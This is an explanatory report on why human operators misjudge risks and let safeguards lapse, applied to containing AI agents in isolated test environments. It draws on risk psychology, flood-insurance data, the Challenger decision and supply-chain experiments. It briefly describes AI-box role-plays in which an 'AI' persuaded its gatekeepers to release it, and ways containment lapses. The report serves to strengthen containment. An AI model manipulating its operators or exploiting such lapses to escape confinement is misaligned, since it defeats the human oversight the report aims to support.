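# Why people misjudge the consequences of decisions and let security measures lapse, and what this means for containing advanced AI

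## The claim about human operators and the terms it uses

Developers often run an AI system inside a restricted computing environment that limits what the system can reach or affect outside it, so that faults and unwanted behaviour have little effect elsewhere. This is usually called containment, though some writers call it confinement or boxing. The container can be software that isolates one program from the rest of a computer, or a whole machine with no network connection. Either way, people have to set the limits and keep them in force.

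The claim is that human operators judge the consequences of their decisions poorly and let security measures lapse over time. If both are true, containment that relies on human operators is weaker than its design suggests. This can happen even if nobody is malicious and the AI system is not especially clever.

### A test machine that must stay offline

Suppose a laboratory keeps one computer for testing an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The agent can run programs and change files, and nobody yet knows how it behaves when a task goes badly, so the laboratory requires the computer to be offline during every run. Between runs, the computer sometimes needs an internet connection so that someone can install or update software. Before each run, an operator must check the network status, close any open connection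 and confirm in a log that the computer is offline. The program that starts the agent relies on the log entry and does not check the connection itself. This example is invented, but some incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 resemble it.

In this report, an operator is a person who runs, supervises or maintains a system and its safeguards. In the example, both the engineer who starts the run and the colleague who installed software the evening before are operators. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm. Some safeguards keep working whether or not anyone is paying attention, as when a computer stays offline because it has no network hardware. A recurring safeguard, like the confirmation in the log, works only if someone keeps doing something, such as checking, patching or renewing.

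Much containment software is also a recurring safeguard, although it looks like a one-time installation. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws for the common products that isolate one program from the rest of a computer. Every major product they checked had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. An operator who never updates such a product will be relying on software with publicly known flaws.

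### Why containment needs both judgement and upkeep

A perfectly sealed container would be useless. Drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argue in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that total isolation would prevent anyone from even observing the system inside, and that a system with no effect on people is of no use or interest to them. Every working container therefore has openings, and somebody decided that each one was safe enough. In the laboratory, someone has to decide whether a link to the office file server counts as an internet connection, and whether the agent may install a program it asks for. These decisions are predictions about consequences, often ones several steps away.

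In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) write that the container provides the mechanism and the developers determine the policy. The right policy depends on how intelligent the developers think the system might be. If they underestimate it, the container will enforce the wrong policy even if it works as designed. Babcock et al. think the first system with human-level general intelligence might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for a narrower range of tasks, in which case the experiment could run without the precautions such a system needs.

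Upkeep is a separate requirement from foreseeing consequences, and either can fail without the other. A laboratory may think carefully about what an open connection could lead to and write a good rule, but later let the check lapse. Another may carry out its check before every run, even though its rule contains an exception for the file server that nobody thought through.

### Where the claim comes from

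Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is the natural place to look for the claim's origin in writing on AI risk. It covers proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. No single sentence in its discussion of confinement contains the whole claim. The parts are spread over several passages, some of which are about a related subject.

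Yampolskiy had earlier described the problem as restricting an AGI to an environment from which it "cannot communicate without authorization", so the definition already assumes a person who can give that authorization. Sotala and Yampolskiy go on to name as a problem that "humans are tasked with guarding machines" that may be far more intelligent than they are.

They are cautiously favourable towards confinement. They see it as a first line of defence and think it may be worth developing ready-made confinement software that is easy and cheap to use, because a project that produced AGI unexpectedly might not have had the motivation to invest much in security. But they warn that such software could promote "a false sense of security", with research teams believing they had done their duty merely because they were running elementary confinement procedures. Overrating the protection that a safeguard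 gives is a particular form of misjudgement, which is one half of the claim.

The half about upkeep most closely resembles a passage outside the confinement section, in a discussion of Oracle AI. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that this keeps humans in charge, since people might lack the "time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence, or confidence to verify the advice". Their example is APACHE, a computer program that advises doctors. As the medical community comes to trust it, acting on its recommendations automatically may become common practice, and challenging them may become harder. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) restates the passage for AI in general and adds that checking would weaken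 particularly after the system had run for a while and earned a reputation as trustworthy. He also makes explicit the survey's unstated assumption that builders are motivated to keep the system confined, which they will be only if they take seriously the possibility that it is dangerous.

All this is thin evidence. The APACHE passage is a forecast of what doctors may come to do and includes no measurements of what they did. It is also about advice, and a doctor who stops questioning a recommendation has not let a security measure lapse. The inference from "people stop checking the answers" to "people stop checking the container" is natural but needs its own support. Agreement among these works adds little, because Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote three of them and Sotala's essay draws on the survey. The works state the worry clearly, but the support for it has to come from psychology and the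 record of security practice.

Much of the early discussion of human weakness in containment was about an AI that talks its guard into letting it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this by playing the AI in role-plays, and he persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to release him although they had a monetary incentive to refuse. Babcock and colleagues reported that others had replicated the result, and a year later remarked in the *Guidelines* that nobody had yet explored how an AI might get people to open a container accidentally. Ordinary lapses differ from both cases because nobody, human or machine, is trying to cause them.

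The *Guidelines* also give a reason for optimism. Most research on human factors in security is about laypeople or staff spread through a large company, whereas only a very small number of people need to deal with an AGI directly, and a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. This is a fair point as long as the number stays small. But the *Guidelines* also say in the same discussion that very high stakes cause stress, which makes mistakes more likely.

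### Three ways to leave the connection open

A lapse is an occasion when a safeguard that should be working is not, because of something an operator did or failed to do. On the test machine, a lapse means that the agent is running with the connection open while the log entry is "offline". The log doesn't record why this happened, and there are at least three quite different explanations.

The operator may understand the facts about the machine but misjudge the harm. She sees that the connection is open and thinks it does not matter, because the agent is only sorting some text files, the run will take ten minutes, and the link goes only to an internal server. Babcock and colleagues warn that the actions that release an AI "can look harmless or unrelated", especially to non-experts who do not understand what plugging something in can lead to. They propose working out in advance which actions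 carry unintuitive risks and warning the people nearby. A laboratory can also remove the need for her judgement by banning all connections, which works if whoever wrote the rule judged better than she would have.

Or the operator failed to notice that the connection was open. She knows what an open connection could lead to and would close it at once if she saw it. But a colleague opened it last night, the status line looks almost the same as on every other day, and her previous 199 checks all found the machine offline. She misses the difference and signs the confirmation in good faith. A lecture on the dangers of AI would not help her, because she already believes all of it. She needs a signal that she cannot overlook, or a program that checks the connection for her. Practice may also help, if someone occasionally leaves the connection open on purpose to see whether she notices. The *Guidelines*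 suggest a second layer of live supervision, tested by "appropriately varied drills".

The remaining possibility is that she decided the precaution wasn't worth the trouble. She sees the open connection and accepts that it could do harm, but the agent's task depends on software that the machine downloads as it works. If she closed the connection, she would have to spend an hour collecting the pieces by hand, and the results are due at noon. Babcock and colleagues had this sort of workaround in mind when they wrote that physical isolation is harder than it sounds, because developers may "create unintended connections to work around technical problems". In the *Guidelines* they treat it as a leading risk for their own proposals. A researcher might find a container usable up to a point, then break something essential to security to get past a limitation. They expect this to happen because tools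 do not work inside the container or because configuration is too much of a nuisance.

A local copy of the software would change this operator's behavior because it removes the hour's work, and a manager who lets the deadline slip might change it too. More warnings or a brighter status light will not. Sotala and Yampolskiy propose a similar remedy when they argue for cheap, ready-made confinement tools. They also note that regulation may prove ineffective if developers follow only the letter of the rules while privately regarding them as annoying hindrances. This applies to the operator as well, since she can follow the letter of the laboratory's rule by signing a log.

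Not every lapse of this sort is a mistake. If the danger is tiny and the hour is valuable, skipping the precaution may be sensible. But the operator gives up the hour, while an accident would mostly harm other people.

The cases differ in what information would have changed the operator's action. The operator who failed to notice needed only to be told that the connection was open. The one who misjudged the harm needed to be told what could come of it. The one with the deadline already knew both, so telling her would not have changed what she did. In practice the causes overlap, since a person who stands to lose an hour has a motive to believe that the connection is harmless. Babcock and colleagues make a related point when they sort containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdens the developers. They expect researchers who believe they are far from human-level AI to accept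 only simple and convenient measures. How much precaution people accept depends on how dangerous they think the system is, so people who underestimate the danger will reject more burdensome measures.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause can do nothing for another, or make it worse. Suppose that after an incident the laboratory requires a second signature. This may catch an open connection that one person overlooked, unless each signer comes to rely on the other. It does little about misjudgement if both signers share a mistaken belief about the file server. It also makes the precaution slower, which gives the operator with the deadline more reason to skip it.

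A program that refuses to start the agent while a connection is open is a better answer to failures to notice, as long as it works. But someone still has to decide which connections it should ignore, and there will probably be an override for emergencies. The operator's judgement and impatience can still affect those exceptions and the use of the override, and the program is one more thing to maintain.

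The same number of lapses can be more or less dangerous depending on their cause. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the laboratory does 500 runs in a year, the connection happens to be open before 10 of them, and the operator misses 5 of the 500 checks. If the lapses fall at random, as lapses of attention roughly might, the expected number of runs with an open connection is 5 × 10/500 = 0.1, and the chance of even one in the year is about one in ten. Lapses made to save time do not fall at random. The precaution takes a glance when the machine is already offline and an hour when the connection is open, so the operator gains by skipping it only when the connection is open. All five lapses may therefore fall on the ten runs where the check mattered, and the agent then runs with an open connection five times in the year. An auditor who counted proper checks would find 99 per cent in both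 cases.

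## Why a long record without accidents weakens precautions

An operator may think an open connection is harmless because she has watched many runs, perhaps a few of them with the connection open, and none ended badly. Psychologists have used laboratory gambles to study what people learn from such a record, and economists have followed homeowners in the years after a flood. In both settings, people tend to protect themselves less against a rare harm when they have not experienced it recently.

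### The same odds, read or experienced

For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students, the description group, read each gamble's payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half, the experience group, saw only two buttons. Each click drew one random outcome from the gamble behind that button, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 students in each group answered each problem.

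In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 1 in 10 chance of losing 32. Accepting the certain loss is like taking a precaution. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so a student who wanted to minimise the average loss would choose the certain loss. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent did so, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned the odds by clicking.

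The table gives all six problems, with the share of students who chose the option that was better on average.

| Better option on average | Other option | Chose the better option after reading | Chose the better option after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
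| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differ by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference is statistically significant in every problem except the second. Researchers call this the description–experience gap. People give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. This weight is inferred from the students' choices, and nobody asked them what they believed. In the first and fourth problems, the students who learned by clicking did better, apparently because those who read the odds gave the rare outcome too much weight.

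Much of the gap arose because the students stopped after a median of 15 draws, about seven from each gamble, and a 1 in 10 event fails to appear in seven draws nearly half the time. In the precaution problem, all 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than its probability implied chose to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Even with longer samples, more people can underestimate a rare risk than overestimate it, even if they all reason perfectly well from what they saw. Hertwig and colleagues calculate what happens if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring. About 285 people will see the event twice, which matches its true probability, 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never.

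The students also seemed to give more weight to their most recent draws. The second half of their draws predicted 75 per cent of their final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 per cent. A rare event is unlikely to be among a person's most recent experiences.

### How much of the gap is bad luck in sampling

Twenty-five students per problem, playing for cents, are a small basis for a claim about people in general. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap much smaller than 36 points. The gap was 9.7 points when measured by shifts in the direction that underweighting predicts, and 13.4 points when choices were compared with prospect theory, the standard model of how people choose between described gambles.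 On the first measure, 21 of 33 data sets showed the gap.

The gap averaged 20.2 points when one option was certain and about 7.5 when both were risky. It also widened as the rare outcome became rarer, but only when one option was certain. Precautions usually involve a certain option, because the operator accepts a known loss now to avoid an uncertain one. The 20.2-point gap is therefore probably the better guide to decisions in the laboratory, although few real precautions remove a risk entirely.

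The largest cause of the gap that Wulff and colleagues identify is sampling error, the difference between the true odds and the frequencies a person happens to see. In 36 per cent of the trials in which people decided for themselves when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome. But sampling error cannot be the whole explanation, because a gap remained when several teams reduced or eliminated it, for instance by making people draw 100 times or by showing the readers exactly what the clickers had seen. The gap in those experiments ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8. Subtracting one average from another would not give a reliable estimate of sampling error's share, because the experiments used different gambles and some of the methods had side effects.

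Researchers disagree about why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the cause is sampling error, meaning that people see rare events less often than the true odds imply. Barron and Ursino replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that sampling error doesn't fully explain the underweighting. Telling operators the odds would be enough if they only lack information, but not if they also discount what they know. If a harm is rare enough, though, sampling error alone is enough to make operators underweight it, since hardly any of them will ever have seen it happen.

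A more serious objection is that the students in the experience group started out knowing nothing, whereas an operator has usually read a risk assessment. Some experiments have given people both a description of the odds and experience of the outcomes. People who knew the odds chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they preferred the gamble. So a written warning may well guide an operator in her first week but have much less influence a few months later.

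### What a quiet period proves

It is reasonable to relax precautions somewhat after a quiet period, since every day without harm is evidence that the risk is low. How much to relax them depends on how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that without a certain precaution, a harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on any given day, independently of other days. If the daily chance is *p*, the probability of *n* days without the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 90 per cent for 100 days (0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 16 per cent for five years (0.999¹⁸²⁵), so the chance that the harm occurs at least once in five years is about 84 per cent. A laboratory that drops the precaution for a 100-day trial will therefore probably see no harm and conclude that the precaution was unnecessary. If it then goes without the precaution for five years, it will probably suffer the harm.

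The 100 quiet days should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Suppose an operator initially thinks the daily risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The probability of 100 quiet days is about 90 per cent at the higher risk and almost 100 per cent at the lower one. After seeing them, she should lower her probability that the higher risk is correct only from 50 to 47.5 per cent.

Statisticians use the rule of three for this kind of problem. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the logarithm is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred quiet days therefore rule out only a daily risk above 3 per cent, which is 30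 times the risk in the example. To rule out a risk above 1 in 1,000, the laboratory would need about 3,000 quiet days, or more than eight years.

People easily count the wrong trials when they estimate a danger. The operator in the earlier example had made 199 checks and found the machine offline each time. By the rule of three, the connection is open before fewer than about 1.5 per cent of runs. But the checks do not show what an agent would do with an open connection, because no agent had one in those runs. As long as a safeguard works, the record looks the same whether the danger behind it is large or negligible. If the operator later leaves the connection open ten times without harm, she has ten relevant trials, and they are compatible with a risk of about one in four per run.

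The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. When a laboratory replaces one AI agent with a more capable one, the runs with the old agent are weak evidence about the new one, and the count largely starts again. A long quiet period can also make people more likely to miss a problem. Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, for instance, and users may come to trust an AI agent that has behaved well so far.

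One response is to state the risk over a longer period. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes a protective decision as a choice between a certain loss and the chance of a much larger one, and notes that companies and individuals often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes. Broad bracketing means judging many such decisions together. A daily risk of one in 1,000 is equivalent to a risk of 84 per cent over five years, but the five-year figure makes it much harder to think of the harm as something that won't happen.

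### Flood insurance after the water has gone

Flood insurance in the United States is a precaution that owners must keep renewing, since a policy lapses after one year unless they pay again. Official maps show the flood zone of every property, so owners can look up their risk. The federal government sets premiums nationally, so a flood barely changes the price of insurance in the place it hits. If people there buy more insurance after a flood, they have probably changed their minds about the risk.

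Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied communities hit by large regional floods between 1990 and 2007. The number of flood insurance policies per person was 8 per cent higher in the year of the flood than in the year before, and 9 per cent higher a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, the rise and decline repeated. Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood added very little information, and an owner who used the whole record would hardly have reacted. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, insurance purchases rose about a third as much. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) found a similar short-lived rise in data from Georgia covering more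 than three decades.

In a later summary, Gallagher (2014) suggested that homeowners are less able to use information from many years ago when they judge a present risk. Some of the decline may also come from new residents who never saw the flood, since the data cover whole communities. The evidence on this is mixed. The extra insurance disappeared quickly in growing communities and stayed close to its higher level in shrinking ones, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ reliably from counties with few. To address both causes, a laboratory would have to remind staff who forget an incident and tell newcomers about it.

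*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) tracked how long individual flood insurance policies stayed in force. Of 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73 per cent were still in force after one year, 49 per cent after two and 20 per cent after eight. Policies that began between 2001 and 2006 lasted a median of two to four years. Americans at the time had lived in their homes for a median of five to six years, so moving house explains some of the lapses but probably not most of them.

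According to Carrier Management (2013), Howard Kunreuther, one of the three, told a conference that many owners cancel after several years of paying without making a claim. The figures fit the idea that years without a claim lead owners to cancel, but they also fit other explanations. The steepest fall comes after the first year, before anyone has gone long without a claim. Some families may have run short of money. Banks may also be at fault. Owners in high-risk zones who have a federally backed mortgage must hold flood insurance, and a bank asks for proof when it grants the loan but may never check that the owner renews.

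Owners who made a small claim in their first year kept their flood insurance longer than those with no claim, as one would expect if experience matters. But those who made a very large claim dropped their policies sooner. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that these owners may have moved away, or may have believed that another flood was unlikely so soon after the last. They found no significant difference between high-risk and low-risk zones in how long owners kept their policies, but *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance*, published by Resources, reports that owners kept them longer where the risk was higher and the law could require cover.

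Together, the flood studies are good evidence that protection rises after a disaster and then declines. They are weaker evidence about why, and they don't show that every cancellation is a mistake. Most owners paid 30 to 40 per cent more than the expected damage, according to Gallagher, so some may have been right to cancel.

### Near misses that people count as successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by chance did not. It should be a valuable lesson, because it reveals a danger without doing harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they evaluate them as successes and then feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk that person would calculate.

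In one of the experiments, all participants saw data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses (Dillon and Tinsley, electronic companion). Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen described a similar simulation in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Participants controlled a Mars rover. A severe sandstorm was almost certain and, if it came, had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About three quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with only 13 per cent of the others. In another study described in the article, students and space-industry staff judged a fictional manager who had skipped an investigation into a design flaw. They praised the manager about as much when luck saved the mission as when nothing went wrong.

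Some of this is rational. If each storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, a rover would survive three storms only about 22 per cent of the time, so a few safe passages are a reason to doubt the figure. A participant whose calculated risk had fallen would give a lower number when asked, whereas one whose felt risk alone had fallen would still say 40 per cent and drive on.

What people learn from a near miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and examine when they lead to complacency and when to action. Their examples include households facing a hurricane and oil rigs in the path of a storm. According to the abstract, quoted by the security writer Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*,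 people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to become more careful.

The wording of a log entry may therefore affect what the next operator does. Suppose an agent runs overnight with its internet connection open and happens not to use it. "No incident" would be accurate, but the next operator could take it to mean that leaving the connection open is safe. The operator is more likely to close the connection after reading "The agent had internet access for nine hours and nothing would have stopped it from using it," which is also accurate.

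### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

When a whole group becomes less cautious, it can write the looser standard into decisions that outlast the people who made them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the American space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called what led up to the launch "normalization of deviance", meaning that a group gradually comes to accept a departure from its own safety rules as normal.

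The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against hot gas. Under the design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them. Vaughan describes a sequence that repeated over the next four years. A flight would produce a sign of danger, and the engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, would formally acknowledge it. They would investigate, conclude that the risk was acceptable and record their reasons, and the shuttle would fly again. Their reasons were serious. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with more erosion than any flight had caused, and each joint had a second ring in case the first failed.

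Each decision changed the standard for the next. Once the engineers had accepted some erosion, they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the design, which allowed none. In January 1985, after an unusually cold launch, they found that hot gas had got past a first ring. Later that year they learned that the first ring in another joint had failed to seal and that the gas had begun to erode the second. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight that followed. On the evening before the last launch, with a very cold night forecast, engineers at Thiokol advised against flying. NASA's managers challenged their data, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and a joint failed the next morning.

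Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that people had wrongly treated earlier flights with the same flaw as an argument for flying with it again. He also rejected the idea that the uneroded part of a ring was a margin of safety. Since the rings were never meant to erode, the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

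Before the Challenger accident, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three, that record could only rule out a risk of loss above roughly 1 in 8 per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 79 per cent. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

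Normalization of deviance differs from both complacency and deliberate rule-breaking. Complacent people stop looking, but the engineers inspected the rings after the flights, measured the damage, ran tests and wrote reports. They and their managers also recorded each decision to accept the damage and sent it up the chain for approval, whereas people who knowingly break a rule usually try to hide it. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but she concluded that they had largely followed the rules, and that the rules had let them redefine the damage as acceptable.

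The same could happen on the test machine. Say that in March a team connects it to the file server for a single run, records the reason and sees no harm. By June the connection is a standing exception to the rule. In September someone asks for a second exception, arguing that it is no riskier than the first. Each step is small and someone has approved it. An auditor will find the paperwork complete and will notice the problem only by comparing the machine with the original rule.

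Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan emphasizes culture when she should emphasize power. He argued, in effect, that the flaw had not become normal to everyone, since engineers opposed the launch and managers overrode them. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure of the joint could kill people. Vaughan answers that the engineers who objected that evening had accepted the risk on earlier flights, and that the managers followed the usual procedures for deciding a launch. Both could be right, since years of accepted damage may explain why nobody had grounded the shuttle by January 1986, and the managers' authority may explain why the objection failed that night.

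Vaughan's account also has a selection problem, because she began with a disaster and worked backwards, and in hindsight almost any accepted anomaly looks like a warning. Engineers constantly find departures from the design, investigate them and correctly decide that they don't matter, but those cases get little attention. Without knowing how many there are, one can't say how often this kind of drift ends in an accident, or even tell it apart from ordinary learning while it is happening. A partial test is whether the engineers know why the anomaly is harmless and under what conditions. If they accept it mainly because nothing has happened yet, they probably haven't learned anything. The O-ring case falls in between, because the engineers had real test results but very few on the effects of cold.

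### Replacing a rare large penalty with a common small one

If people skip a precaution because in their experience nothing bad happens when they do, an organisation can try to change that experience. Ido Erev, who worked on the 2004 button experiment, and his colleagues propose that enforcers should react mildly to every violation they can see.

An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose that skipping a check saves an operator one hour. Under one scheme, an auditor catches 1 skipped check in 200 and imposes a penalty that the operator minds as much as 400 hours of extra work. Under another, a supervisor catches 4 in 5 and makes the operator redo the preparation, which takes two and a half hours. The expected penalty for skipping is equivalent to two hours of work in both cases, so an operator who calculated this would follow the rule under either scheme. But an operator who learns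 from experience could skip 50 checks under the first scheme and still have a 78 per cent chance of never having been caught, by which time skipping will look like a good habit. Under the second, she would have only a 4 per cent chance of skipping two checks in a row without being caught.

In a 2010 paper on what they call gentle rule enforcement, Erev and three colleagues supported the idea with simulations and experiments. The simulations suggested that mild penalties can work on people who learn from experience, provided that the chance of detection is high enough. One experiment took place during final exams at the Technion, where invigilators normally began by drawing up a seating plan. The plan would help to prove cheating later, but drawing it up kept them too busy to give early warnings. For each of seven courses, the researchers had the invigilators in one room postpone the plan.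 In all seven, students in that room reported less cheating than those in the room with the usual procedure. This is encouraging, although the students' impressions are not a direct measure of cheating.

Penalties only work when someone can see the violation, so an open connection that nobody detects goes unpunished. They would have done nothing about the O-rings, because the people who accepted the damage were following the procedure. Penalties may also give operators a reason not to report near misses.

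A mild penalty can even make violations more common. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a low price for coming late. An operator with a noon deadline could likewise accept a one-minute reprimand if leaving the connection open saves her an hour. She has much less reason to leave it open if the program that starts the agent usually detects the connection and makes her restart the preparation.

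## Misjudging delayed consequences and one's own control

People learn little about rare harms from experience, and they learn more about common outcomes only if they can tell which decision led to which outcome. Operators often can't, because the consequences of a decision may come months later, build up too slowly for anyone to notice, or depend on what other people decide afterwards.

An operator might link the test machine to the file server in March, and a colleague might let the file server fetch updates from the internet in June. Each decision looks harmless, but together they may give the agent a path to the internet. If the agent uses that path in September, people will naturally first ask what changed that month. Foreseeing the problem in March would have been harder still, because the number of possible paths multiplies with every step. If each machine links to three others, up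 to 3 machines are one step from the test machine, 9 more are two steps away and 27 more are three steps away, so an operator who checks only the direct links may examine just 3 of 39 machines.

### Ordering beer that is already on its way

The best-known experiment on delayed consequences uses the Beer Distribution Game, a board game from MIT. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published in a journal in 1989), Sterman analysed how 44 people, a mix of MIT business school students and company executives, played it.

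Four players run a supply chain. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. An order usually takes at least four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case that the player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. Players see their own stock and the orders that reach them, and they aren't allowed to talk to one another. Everyone bets a dollar, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the pot.

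Customers order 4 cases a week at first, then 8 cases a week from week 5 on. That is the only outside change, yet every team produced large swings. Orders grew as they passed up the chain, reaching an average peak of 32 cases a week at the factory, four times what customers were buying. Players first ran out of beer and owed an average of 35 cases at the worst point. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and stocks rose to an average peak of 40 cases.

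The game is too complex for anyone to calculate the perfect strategy, so Sterman simulated a simple ordering rule that used only information the players had, and searched for the settings that gave the lowest costs. Real teams' costs were ten times as high on average.

The same rule, with different settings, also describes what the players did:

order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × beer on order)

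Here *α* is the share of a shortfall that a player tries to make up each week, and *β* is the fraction of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with *β* = 0 ignores an order until it arrives. Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders, and it explained 71 per cent of their variation on average. Costs were lowest with *β* = 1, but the players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of the beer they had on order.

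One factory manager had *α* = 0.65 and *β* = 0, which means ignoring beer already on order. Faced with a shortfall of 30 cases, such a player orders about 20 extra. New beer takes three weeks to produce, so the shortfall remains and the player orders about 20 extra in each of the next two weeks. Nearly 60 cases are then on their way to fill a gap of 30. In the actual game, this player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later climbed to 69. Another factory manager, who counted everything on order, had a customer whose orders rose to 50 a week, but kept the factory's orders steadier than the customer's.

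After the game, Sterman's players sketched what they thought the customers had ordered. Most drew orders rising steeply to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. Some refused to believe the true pattern when they saw it. Many said that better forecasts of demand would have helped, but even a perfect forecast does little for a player who forgets the beer they have ordered but not yet received. People who blame an outside cause have no reason to change the decision rule that produced the trouble, so Sterman doubts that seeing bad results is enough to teach them.

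Players' uncertainty about what customers would do doesn't fully explain the swings in orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players the probabilities of different levels of demand and removed other practical causes of the swings, but orders still swung more as they moved up the chain. The sample is a weaker point in Sterman's experiment, since he kept only 11 of 48 games after discarding those with bookkeeping errors. However, the discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so he probably understated the costs.

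Laboratory managers may make a similar mistake when they adjust safeguards. After an incident, they might add an approval step that takes a month to reduce lapses. Seeing no improvement after a week, they add a second step and then a third. Operators now have more steps than the incident justified and start looking for ways around them, so the managers cut back, perhaps too far. This is conjecture, since nobody in these experiments was managing a safeguard.

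### Totals that grow while additions shrink

The beer game is hard, with four players and several delays, but people also make mistakes on problems with no delays. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus, and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

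Almost everyone could read the graph. When asked in which minute the most people entered the store, 96 per cent answered correctly, and 95 per cent correctly identified when the most people left. But only 44 per cent could say when the most people were in the store, and only 31 per cent could say when the fewest were.

The task requires no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, so the store is fullest then. After that more people leave than enter, and the gap between the two lines is clearly larger than before, so the store is emptiest at the end. The most common mistakes were to pick the minute when arrivals most exceeded departures as the fullest (29 per cent) and the minute when departures most exceeded arrivals as the emptiest (30 per cent). Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, meaning that people expect a total to rise and fall with what flows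 into it. The errors persisted in further experiments with shorter data series, other ways of showing the data, more familiar settings and stronger incentives.

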